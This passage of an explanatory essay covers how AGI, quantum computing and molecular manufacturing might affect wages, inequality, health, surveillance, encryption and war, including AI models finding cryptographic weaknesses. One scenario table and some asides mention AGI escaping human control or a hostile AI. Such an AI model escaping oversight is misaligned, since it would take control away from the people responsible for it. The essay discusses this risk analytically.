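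Simulations of FeMoco might help improve ammonia production, which uses between 1 and 2 percent of the world's energy. If a quantum computer helped chemists find a catalyst that saved 1 percent of all energy, the saving would be very valuable today, but in an economy that doubled every year it would be worth only about five days of growth.

A better solar material could matter more. If a new panel produced twice as much power for the same energy spent making it, its energy payback time would halve, and an economy whose growth was limited by energy could grow up to twice as fast. A quantum computer might help find such a material, but so might a chemist or AI running on ordinary computers.

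## Work, health and the distribution of power

An economy could double in size every year while most people in it got poorer, if the gains went to those who own the machines. AGI and capable robots would be enough to take away most of labour's share of income, even without quantum computing or molecular manufacturing. Molecular manufacturing matters more for health, where the hope is that machines in the bloodstream could repair the body and stop ageing. It could also let people make what they need at home, which might spread power widely or leave it with whoever controls the factories. Quantum computing plays only a small part in any of these changes.

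### What would set wages

Once a computer can do an accountant's job, no firm has much reason to pay an accountant more than the computer costs to run. Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI extends this to every kind of work, including physical work if "computing" also covers the energy that machines use. Wages do not fall to zero, because computing is scarce and a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. But labour's share of all income can be at most

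H / (Q + H),

where Q is the computing power of all machines and H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone.

Restrepo quotes estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and at least 10¹⁶ for one human brain. If a machine needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, replacing 8 billion people would take about 80,000 times today's computing power. The limit on labour's share would fall to one half after about 16 doublings of computing power and to 1 percent after about 23. Drexler's designs promise computers 10,000 times as efficient, which would provide 13 of those doublings without using more energy. Molecular manufacturing could therefore speed up the change, but ordinary chips could also bring it about.

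Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise. Restrepo argues that total wages would not drop below their old level, because a representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as before. Wages in some occupations could still fall sharply. The argument assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources, but the zone would also need land and energy, which AI companies might want.

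An average hectare of wheat feeds about 13 people. If it were covered with solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre, the same hectare could power 400 machines, each using one kilowatt to do one person's work. The landowner could charge the machines' owners far more rent than any farmer could pay. Restrepo replies that AGI would also increase the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would rise, though people who own no land would receive none of the income from land.

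*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) concludes that wages fall to zero as AGI capital accumulates without limit. Its mathematics does not support this, because the paper uses a standard production function in which extra machines normally make each worker more productive. A collapse in wages would need some other cause, such as competition for land.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate the easiest tasks first and workers gradually move to the others. If computing is plentiful and only software limits automation, the last human task in an occupation can disappear suddenly, and pay drops with it. Cheap molecular computers would make a sudden drop more likely.

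### Who would own the income

In a fully automated economy, nearly all income would come from property, which people own in very unequal amounts. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all property earned the same rate of return in such an economy, the Gini coefficient for incomes would rise to about 0.75.

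Inequality would probably rise further. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and homes don't help build robots. Company shares would gain value, but 42 percent of Americans own none. Trammell and Patel think a Gini coefficient of 0.95 is possible. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Small differences would then compound. If two families started with the same wealth, and one earned and reinvested 10 percent a year while the other earned and reinvested 5 percent, the first would be about ten times as rich after 50 years. At present, extra machines raise wages because they need workers, which limits this kind of divergence. Full automation would remove that limit. It would also end the usual way poor countries catch up, which is by bringing modern equipment to workers who have too little of it.

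Molecular manufacturing could change which property is worth owning. A factory that copied itself in an hour from cheap chemicals would soon be too common to earn its owner much. Trammell and Patel describe a similar effect in a desert where the owners of oases keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp and water is so cheap that they all end up with less. Income would go instead to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, probably land, energy and legally protected designs.

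Nobody has settled who would own those designs. Jerome Glenn, co-founder of the Millennium Project, a research group that studies the future, raises the question in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*. An AGI might produce an invention using contributions from many people, programs and sensors around the world, and those people and the owners of the programs and sensors could all claim a share.

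Ownership of the machines matters more than their total earnings. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) proposes a "power shift function", the share of income that goes to AGI labour and AGI-owned capital. That share could be 95 percent whether one company controlled every machine or all citizens benefited equally, so it is a poor guide to how people would live.

### Basic income, capital taxes and public computing

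The most familiar remedy is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) includes a scenario in which the US Congress rejects a payment of $20,000 a year per person, which would cost about $6.7 trillion. This is a little over a fifth of American output today, but it would be less than 3 percent if output grew eightfold, so the difficulty in a very rich economy would be collecting the money.

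Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital. They want it to be global, since owners could otherwise move their assets to a country without one. Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that such arguments conflate several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, who actually pays a tax and how countries would coordinate. Restrepo suggests another approach, treating computing as a public resource like land and sharing out what it earns.

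The Millennium Project also describes an "Invest in What Replaces You" movement, in which truck drivers buy into driverless trucks and manage their schedules from home. The approach works only for people who start early. A driver who saved $5,000 a year for ten years at 5 percent interest would have about $63,000, less than half the price of many new heavy trucks. If automation arrived within two or three years, the driver would have little to invest.

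*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) warns that demand would collapse without wages. The owners of machines could prevent this by spending or investing their income, but companies that sell everyday goods to ordinary people would still have a good reason to support a basic income.

### Three scenarios for 2050

The Millennium Project's three scenarios all have a world workforce of 6 billion in 2050, and AGI appears in the 2030s in each of them:

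| | It's Complicated | Political/Economic Turmoil | If Humans Were Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Spreads unevenly, and some governments resist it | Few safeguards, and some AGI escapes human control | Developers cooperate early on safety |
| Other technologies | Synthetic biology, quantum computing through the cloud | Local 3D printing, nanotech sensors and armies | Synthetic biology, atomically precise manufacturing |
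| Employed or self-employed | 4 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion |
| In informal work | 1 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Unemployed or in transition | 1 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Basic income | In some countries, mostly after 2035 | Not in place in time | Widespread |
| Ending | Richer but insecure, with very powerful companies | Martial law, organised crime and despair | Relative peace, with most people choosing their own work |

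AGI arrives at about the same time in all three scenarios, so their endings differ mainly because of what governments and developers do. In the second, leaders do not foresee how quickly technology will destroy jobs and have no long-term plan when it does. In the third, falling living costs make a basic income affordable from the mid-2030s. Taxes and licences for robots cover 11 percent of the basic income's new costs, and closing tax havens covers 20 percent. The contrast illustrates why policy matters, but it isn't evidence of how much it matters, because the writers chose the endings.

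Parts of the scenarios have also aged badly. The second puts world unemployment above 15 percent in the early 2020s, but the actual rate stayed below 7 percent. A more serious problem is that in the happier scenarios, 4 billion people still find paid work even though AGI learns faster than they do. One of them, an astronaut's mother, tells stories about her son to millions of listeners, but if one storyteller can reach that many people, few storytellers are needed.

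Quantum computing and molecular manufacturing have little effect on the plots. Quantum computers speed up medical research and help fight cybercrime in the first scenario, and atomically precise manufacturing is one of many reasons for low living costs in the third. Glenn later wrote a version of the third scenario set in 2040 instead of 2050, for a collection from Imagining the Digital Future. In that version, Glenn credits AI with making atomically precise manufacturing possible, which resembles one step in the convergence argument.

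### Machines in the bloodstream

*Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002) describes in detail the best-known design for a medical nanorobot, an artificial red blood cell. Robert Freitas, who also co-wrote the CBN papers on mechanosynthesis, designed it as a hollow sphere one micrometre across, about an eighth the width of a natural red cell. It would contain 18 billion atoms, a billion times as many as the largest carbon pattern CBN has made.

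The sphere holds separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. Its gas pressure can reach 1,000 atmospheres, which Freitas calculates is about a hundredth of what diamond-like walls could safely bear. Simple tanks of oxygen would not be enough, because a cubic centimetre of them would run out in two minutes and carbon dioxide would build up in the blood.

The respirocyte therefore has twelve pumping stations around its equator. Each contains rotors with pockets shaped to hold one kind of molecule. In the lungs, a pocket picks up an oxygen molecule from the blood and turns inward, and a rod pushes the molecule into the tank. In the rest of the body, the oxygen rotors run backwards, while others collect carbon dioxide. Glucose from the blood provides the power, and a very simple computer controls the pumps. A doctor can send instructions with pulses of sound.

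Freitas writes in *Species Respirocytes* that the device could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. An injection of about 5.6 cubic centimetres would match the working oxygen capacity of all a person's blood, and a litre would let a resting person hold their breath for 3.8 hours. The arithmetic for that duration is about right, because the 954 trillion devices in a litre would hold about 54 litres of oxygen at normal pressure, and a resting adult uses roughly a quarter of a litre a minute.

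Freitas also considers failures. If all the power plants in one respirocyte got stuck on, the blood would easily absorb the heat, but a faulty command that turned them on in every device at once would be much more dangerous. The 954 trillion devices, at Freitas's figure of 7.3 picowatts each, would release about 7 kilowatts and burn all the glucose in the blood in around ten seconds.

Freitas expects more advanced nanorobots to kill bacteria, destroy tumours, repair organs and arrest ageing. *A Personal Nanomedical Appliance to Replace Human Blood* (Freitas and Phoenix, 2002) proposed replacing blood with about 500 trillion nanorobots. In 2001 Freitas thought such machines might become possible in 10 to 30 years. Most of that time has passed and nobody has built one, but Freitas is still working on the problem and published a review, *Safe Bloodstream Concentration Limits for Microscale Nanorobots*,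 in 2025.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil made nanorobots the last stage of a plan for greatly extending life. Healthy habits would keep people alive until biotechnology could help them, and biotechnology would keep them alive until nanorobots could repair the damage of ageing. The plan focuses on ageing because curing one disease at a time adds little to life expectancy. Eliminating all cancer would add only about three years, since older people would soon die of something else. If people kept a 25-year-old's risk of death, about 1 in 1,000 a year, they would live another thousand years on average.

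### The body's defences, and drugs without nanorobots

Richard Jones thinks such machines are badly suited to the body. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, he points out that water acts like a very thick liquid at that scale, which adds to the usual problems of jostling and sticky surfaces. A respirocyte avoids the thickness problem because it drifts with the blood instead of swimming. But its thousands of moving parts are exposed to proteins in the blood, which could easily clog them.

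The body would also attack a respirocyte. Cells in the liver and spleen usually remove foreign particles of this size from the blood within minutes, whereas Freitas hopes a respirocyte will last about 20 years. He cites early tests in which diamond-like surfaces provoked little reaction. But the pockets on the rotors cannot be plain diamond, because they have to recognise particular molecules. His book *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA* notes that the body can make antibodies against virtually any foreign chemical group.

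In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that heat does not make precision impossible, because microscopes already position atoms precisely at room temperature. This is a fair point, but the microscopes' tips are attached to large, stiff instruments and do not have to work for years in blood.

Magazine headlines have made Jones's position sound more extreme than it is. The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* reports that the contents page of *IEEE Spectrum* carried the claim in 2008 that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". In the article itself, Jones accepted that biological ones could repair and improve the body. Jones expects success from soft materials that work with the jostling and stickiness at that scale, and gives the example of a drug wrapped in a shell of fatty molecules. Medicine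 has since used this approach successfully. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 enter cells inside fatty particles about 100 nanometres across.

AI could bring large gains in health without any molecular manufacturing. It already designs proteins that bind to chosen targets, and a protein drug can block a virus or mark a cancer cell for destruction. About 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials succeed. If AI raised that to 20 percent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Trials of treatments for ageing would still be slow, because researchers have to wait for participants to get older unless they find early signs that reliably predict the result.

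Even in the Millennium Project's most hopeful scenario, where people live to nearly 100 on average, the main medical advance is an engineered microbe that eats plaque in the brain. Quantum computers might help chemists check how a few difficult drugs react, but most personalised medicine involves analysing patient data, which ordinary computers are better suited to. Respirocytes would need molecular manufacturing but not AGI, except perhaps to design them.

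### Would power spread or concentrate?

A household with a nanofactory, solar panels and a library of free designs could make its own tools, medicines and spare parts. Employers, suppliers and hostile governments would have less power over it. This independence requires molecular manufacturing, since today's 3D printers depend on chips, motors and materials from elsewhere. Local production could also hurt people who have little power now. In the Millennium Project's second scenario, local production destroys the export industries that had employed low-paid workers in Asia and Africa.

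AGI could concentrate power without the other two technologies. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects a handful of giant companies to run the systems that do most of society's work, and then either take over governments or come under their control. Workers would have little power to resist. As Restrepo observes, the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but in a world with AGI their work would not be missed. A government funded by machines would also depend less on taxpayers. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

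Several conditions would decide which tendency wins:

| | Power spreads if | Power concentrates if |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | Any owner can copy one | Makers lock them or sell only the products |
| Designs | Useful designs are free | A few firms own them, or own the AI that creates them |
| AI | Good systems run on computers that people own | Only the largest data centres can run them |
| Energy and materials | Sunlight and common chemicals are enough | Land or special raw materials are scarce |
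| Institutions | Citizens have votes and a share of the assets | Rulers can do without citizens' work and taxes |

The lock on what a nanofactory can make may be the hardest of these to get right. Governments would have good reason to stop home nanofactories from making explosives or poisons, but a lock that blocks dangerous designs can also block a competitor's medicine or a dissident's radio. A head start would also matter. If the number of factories doubled every day, a group that began ten days early would have about a thousand times as many as its rivals, until it ran short of energy or materials.

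Instead of AGI, Aguirre proposes building "Tool AI", systems that may be very capable but do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Governments would limit how much computing anyone could use, which they could enforce because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Nanofactories that freed households from their suppliers could also let AI developers make these chips anywhere, which would make the limits much harder to enforce.

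### Cheap sensors and surveillance

Mass surveillance needs the least new technology of any of these possibilities. Richard Jones warned in Physics World that cheap computing, combined with mass storage and automated image processing, would be "a totalitarian's dream and a libertarian's nightmare". He expected this to come from ordinary improvements in chips and sensors, which are far less advanced than molecular manufacturing.

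Until recently, the main limit on mass surveillance was the number of people needed to watch and listen. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informants for a population of 16 million. AI can now transcribe speech and recognise faces without human watchers or listeners. A person says roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 35 megabytes of text a year, so everything that 100 million people said in a year would fit on hard drives costing perhaps $100,000. This text could be searched without AGI, though AGI would make it easier to understand and act on.

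Smaller sensors are easier to hide, but physics limits what they can detect. A camera with a lens a tenth of a millimetre wide can resolve details down to about 6 millimetres from a metre away and about 6 centimetres from ten metres. Its images might be sharp enough to identify a face across a table but not across a street, and a camera the size of a bacterium would capture almost no detail. Molecular manufacturing would probably improve chemical sensors more than cameras, and those sensors could detect explosives, drugs or traces of a person's DNA.

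The Millennium Project gives nanotech sensors a different effect in each scenario. In the first, they help prevent attacks, although criminals learn to jam them. In the second, they make privacy "an illusion". In the third, where society is mostly peaceful, they prevent much of the kind of terrorism seen in earlier decades. The results depend on who can search the recordings, whether courts can stop the searches and whether citizens can watch officials in return. Medical nanorobots would raise the same issue inside the body, since a respirocyte that responds to a doctor's sound signals might also respond to anyone who learned the code.

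## Encryption, weapons and arms races

Breaking public-key encryption is the most famous potential use of a large quantum computer, and for three decades most experts expected that a quantum computer would be the first to do it. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing new AI models, they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. Forecasts of how AGI and molecular manufacturing would affect war are almost as old, but have much less evidence behind them. In these forecasts, very fast production could make a small lead decisive in war, and runaway machines, individuals or a hostile AI could cause destruction on a vast scale.

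### What Shor's algorithm would break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key even though someone might be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, in which each side publishes one number and keeps a related one private. A software company can use the same method to sign an update, so customers can check where it came from. The method is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private number from the public one.

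*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) lists three main public-key systems. The first, RSA, depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers. The second depends on how hard it is to find which power of a number leaves a given remainder when divided by another number. The third replaces the remainders with points on an elliptic curve, which makes the problem harder for ordinary computers and allows much shorter keys. Shor's algorithm would break all three, because each contains a hidden cycle.

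Elliptic curve cryptography protects web traffic, private messages, software updates, electronic passports and remote access to cloud computers (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). Cryptocurrencies are especially exposed because nobody can reverse a fraudulent payment. Up to 2.3 million bitcoins may be in vulnerable accounts that their owners have abandoned or lost the keys to, so nobody can move the coins somewhere safer.

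Once two computers share a key, they usually encrypt their messages with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a different kind of system with no known cycle. Grover's algorithm could search for a 128-bit AES key, but it would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds, run one after another. Even if each round took only one 31-microsecond gate, the search would take 14 million years.

### How big a quantum computer it would take

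Estimates usually assume RSA-2048, whose public number has 2,048 bits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that factoring it would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) cut this to less than a million without assuming better hardware. Gidney's version of the algorithm works with the remainders that enormous numbers leave when divided by many small primes, instead of storing the numbers themselves. It keeps only the leading digits of the result, which are enough to reveal the cycle. This reduced the number of logical qubits from more than 6,000 to fewer than 1,500, although the calculation takes longer.

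The next large reduction came from error correction. The usual code stores one logical qubit in each block of physical qubits. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses codes that pack many logical qubits into each block, which requires connections between qubits that are not neighbours. Pappalardo and colleagues then applied similar codes to the cat qubits that could also shrink the FeMoco calculation.

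| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | One error per 1,000 gates |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same hardware |
| Webster and colleagues | About 100,000 | About a month | The same error rate, but longer connections |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits that almost never flip between 0 and 1 |

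The last estimate assumes that each cat qubit would go about a hundred years between flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If each one flipped about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Slow hardware also makes the task much harder. Webster and colleagues calculate that a machine that had the error rate of trapped ions but took a millisecond for each round of error correction would need 2.7 million qubits to finish in a month.

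Elliptic-curve keys would probably fall before RSA-2048. Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than half a million superconducting qubits could break one in minutes. They withheld the details of their method but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check the size of the calculation without learning how to do it. Estimates for neutral-atom machines vary more. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) suggests that 26,000 atoms could break an elliptic-curve key in a few days but would take ten to a hundred times as long to factor RSA-2048. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes a far larger machine made of linked modules.

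These reductions are all theoretical, but they leave engineers with much less to do than appeared necessary in 2019. The smallest estimate in the table is about 230 times the number of qubits in Helios, while the 2019 estimate is about 200,000 times that number.

### Recorded traffic and the new standards

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency, or NSA, that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding whether it is too late to protect some kinds of data:

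x + y > z,

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years it will take to replace the encryption, and z is how many years remain until someone can break it. Suppose a hospital has to keep records private for 25 years and needs five years to replace its systems. Some of its records will be exposed unless a suitable quantum computer is at least 30 years away.

Signatures are less urgent, because forging one in 2040 does not help anyone impersonate a bank in 2026. This is probably why the United States has given them a later deadline. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, an order President Trump signed in June requires the most important systems to have new methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and new signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish everything else.

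The replacements belong to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but is designed to resist quantum ones. The main US standards, published in 2024, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the grid in a way that makes it very hard to find the grid point nearest to a given point. No one has found a hidden cycle that would let Shor's algorithm solve this problem, but its difficulty remains unproven. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore recommend using old and new methods together during the transition, so that an attacker has to break both.

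Users get some of the change through automatic updates. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Replacing equipment that cannot accept updates will take longer.

### AI got there first

In 2026 an AI model found a serious weakness in HAWK, one of the proposed replacements. HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a further US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Mathematicians already knew that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find one. The model found one,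 and its attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES that has seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice.

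Checking such results can take longer than finding them. Mythos needed about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. The HAWK result was easier to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes Green's argument that AI had become good at this work at an ideal time, while researchers were still choosing the new standards.

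On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in the main post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin report that the company saw no practical consequences for today's systems but had less long-term confidence in these lattices. The attack is a good example of how AI and quantum computing complement each other, because AI helped find it and carrying it out would require a large quantum computer.

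Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. These networks already faced a deadline on January 1, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Apple, Google and six other technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also called on organisations to switch as soon as possible.

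Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some widely used cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards and are unrelated to the lattice result. The companies did not disclose their methods or name the algorithms, and they moved up the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027.

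Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and he would not say whether it involved quantum computers. The NCSC kept its target of replacing the most important systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that this was not optional.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure, but that was already the minimum size in its older rules, so the suggestion is little evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. On December 3, before the joint statement, experts said in *Cybersecurity experts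 urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They may still be right in the ordinary sense of "cracked", because an attack can be millions of times faster than the previous best and still leave larger keys safe, as happened with HAWK.

One of the converging technologies can bring about an effect that forecasters expected from another. AI can partly substitute for quantum computing in breaking codes, so an estimate of when someone will build a large quantum computer is no longer a safe estimate of when today's encryption will fail. The new standards protect against both threats only because their mathematics happens to differ from whatever the AI models weakened, and future models might find flaws in them too. Officials therefore increasingly recommend cryptographic agility, the ability to replace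 one algorithm with another quickly. The field is developing faster than people are used to, according to NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026).

### How a small lead could decide a war

Gubrud's 1997 paper contains most of the military argument about molecular manufacturing and AGI. Gubrud argues that production would be very fast, new designs would make old weapons obsolete, and autonomous machines would be cheap, so rivals would start an arms race or strike early.

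Factories that copied themselves could build an arsenal in weeks. Gubrud pointed out that a country would then not need to keep many weapons. It could store the designs and start building when a crisis began, so its rivals could not judge its strength by counting its weapons.

Large numbers matter more than they might appear to. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit on one side can fire at any unit on the other. If the two sides start with A and B equally good units and A is larger, the winner ends with

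√(A² − B²)

units. An army of 2,000 would destroy one of 1,000 and still have about 1,730 left. Suppose two countries expand their forces equally fast, but one starts a month earlier. If the forces double every year, the leader has 6 percent more units and would lose two-thirds of them while winning. If they double every two weeks, it has about four and a half times as many and would lose less than 3 percent. Real wars have terrain, allies and hidden forces, so Lanchester's formula exaggerates how tidy the victory would be, but the effect of a short doubling time is real.

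The second premise is that AGI could design something that rival countries couldn't counter. In a 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, list such "wonder weapons" first among five hard problems that AGI poses for national security. The worst case would be a way to disable another country's nuclear forces before it could use them. The December announcement about encryption is a mild example of a sudden advantage. While the details stay secret, the US government and its partners know of weaknesses that other governments may not.

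Autonomous weapons also make it politically easier to fight, because they need few soldiers. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann studied this problem in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), mainly for weapons that ordinary nanotechnology could improve. He recommended bans on uncrewed armed vehicles and very small mobile robots. In 2017 he and Frank Sauer added that the autonomous weapons of two opponents might react to each other faster than people could intervene, so a false alarm could lead to a battle before anyone had decided to fight.

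The final premise is about the incentives of a country that is falling behind. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why such a country might start a war that would hurt both sides. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of winning today, and its losses from fighting would equal 20 percent of what is at stake. War is then worth 30 percent of the stakes to it. If its chance of winning will soon drop to 5 percent, its rival will be able to dictate terms and leave it with very little. It may therefore attack at once, unless the rival can credibly promise not to exploit the lead. Such promises are hard to believe when the lead depends on software and factories that outsiders cannot inspect.

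### Deterrence, diffusion and delay

Nuclear weapons change Fearon's calculation. If a war would do each side as much damage as everything at stake is worth, a 50 percent chance of winning no longer justifies fighting, and even a country that is falling behind does better by waiting. A large conventional lead is also of limited use to a country whose opponent can destroy its cities.

To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy almost every nuclear weapon its rival had. If the rival had 200 warheads and each had an independent 99 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be 13 percent. The chances might not be independent, since one flaw in a communications system could disable many warheads at once. But the attacker would be risking its own cities on a plan it could not fully test in advance. Gubrud worried instead that new weapons might make governments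 doubt that they could retaliate, and that a frightened government might act before it knew whether its doubts were justified.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence for AI. A country would hold back from building superintelligence to dominate others because it would expect them to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would have to notice a dangerous project in time, but a software breakthrough may be much harder to see than a missile base. Sabotage could also start a war, which deterrence is meant to prevent.

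Another answer is that leads in technology rarely last. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other, and they warned in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not use this position to conquer the Soviet Union, but at the end of 1946 it had only about ten atomic bombs, because making the material for them was slow. Molecular manufacturing might remove that kind of limit, in which case even a few weeks' lead could matter.

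Armed forces are usually slow to adopt new weapons. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Governments have been slow even when the technology was mostly software and the danger was obvious. Shor published his algorithm in 1994, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing the encryption it would break. War can greatly shorten these delays. Ukraine produced more than a million small drones in 2024 and often changed their designs within weeks. However, these were simple machines made largely from parts already on sale.

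Deterrence and delay make a sudden, decisive victory unlikely until someone has both mature molecular manufacturing and a way to avoid nuclear retaliation, but an arms race can start without either. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Governments that believe AGI will be decisive may race to build it whether or not they are right, which would leave them less time to test what they build.

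### Runaway replicators

Runaway self-replication is the most famous danger of molecular manufacturing, and one of the least likely. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 68 billion machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, provided they did not run out of chemicals. His serious warning was that tough replicators able to feed on almost anything might spread on the wind, out-compete natural bacteria and destroy the living world within days.

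Freitas analyzed this scenario in 2000 in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* ("ecophagy" means eating an ecosystem). The main limit he found was heat. He assumed that converting a kilogram of living matter into replicators would take about 100 megajoules. All living things have a dry weight of about 1.1 trillion tonnes, so converting them all would take roughly 10²³ joules. Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would need 20 months to do this, and that faster ones would produce more heat and be easier to detect. Over 20 months, the conversion would use about 2,000 terawatts, a hundred times the power people use today.

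Energy would also limit the replicators. Burning a kilogram of dry plant matter releases less than 20 megajoules, so replicators living on plants would have to burn at least five kilograms for every kilogram they converted. On these figures, they could turn at most about a sixth of the living world into copies of themselves, and doing so would destroy the rest as fuel.

Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would give people time to respond. This is less certain for replicators that multiply exponentially, because they would give off most of their heat in the last few doublings. Monitors would have to find the machines themselves much earlier, and defenders would need some way to stop them.

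Chris Phoenix and Drexler made a stronger argument in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), that a nanofactory does not need to contain anything that could live in the wild. It can be fixed in place, depend on purified chemicals and an electricity supply, and receive its instructions from an outside computer. It could make all the parts of another nanofactory and still be no more able to escape than a desktop printer. A free-living replicator would have to find and digest raw materials, collect energy, move about and carry all its own instructions. These abilities would make it a worse factory, so a company would have no reason to add them.

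By this argument, an accident is very unlikely, but Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone might one day be able to build such a replicator on purpose. They thought other misuse of molecular manufacturing, especially for weapons, deserved more immediate attention.

Biology may produce a similar danger sooner. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Such bacteria might escape many of the immune defences and predators that control ordinary ones. The scientists thought making them was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try. As with encryption, a danger people associated with one technology might come from another, because living cells already copy themselves.

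### Mass destruction by individuals

Joy's essay in *Wired* focused more on how many people could cause a disaster than on accidents. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, large factories and closely guarded information, so only governments have built them. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need little more than knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and feared that self-replication would let a small group do as much damage as a large army.

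If 100 million people owned a nanofactory or an AI system that could help them cause a disaster, and one in 10 million tried in a given year, there would be about ten attempts a year. Deterrence might work well against governments, which have cities and populations to lose, but it would do little to stop someone who expected to die or hoped to stay anonymous.

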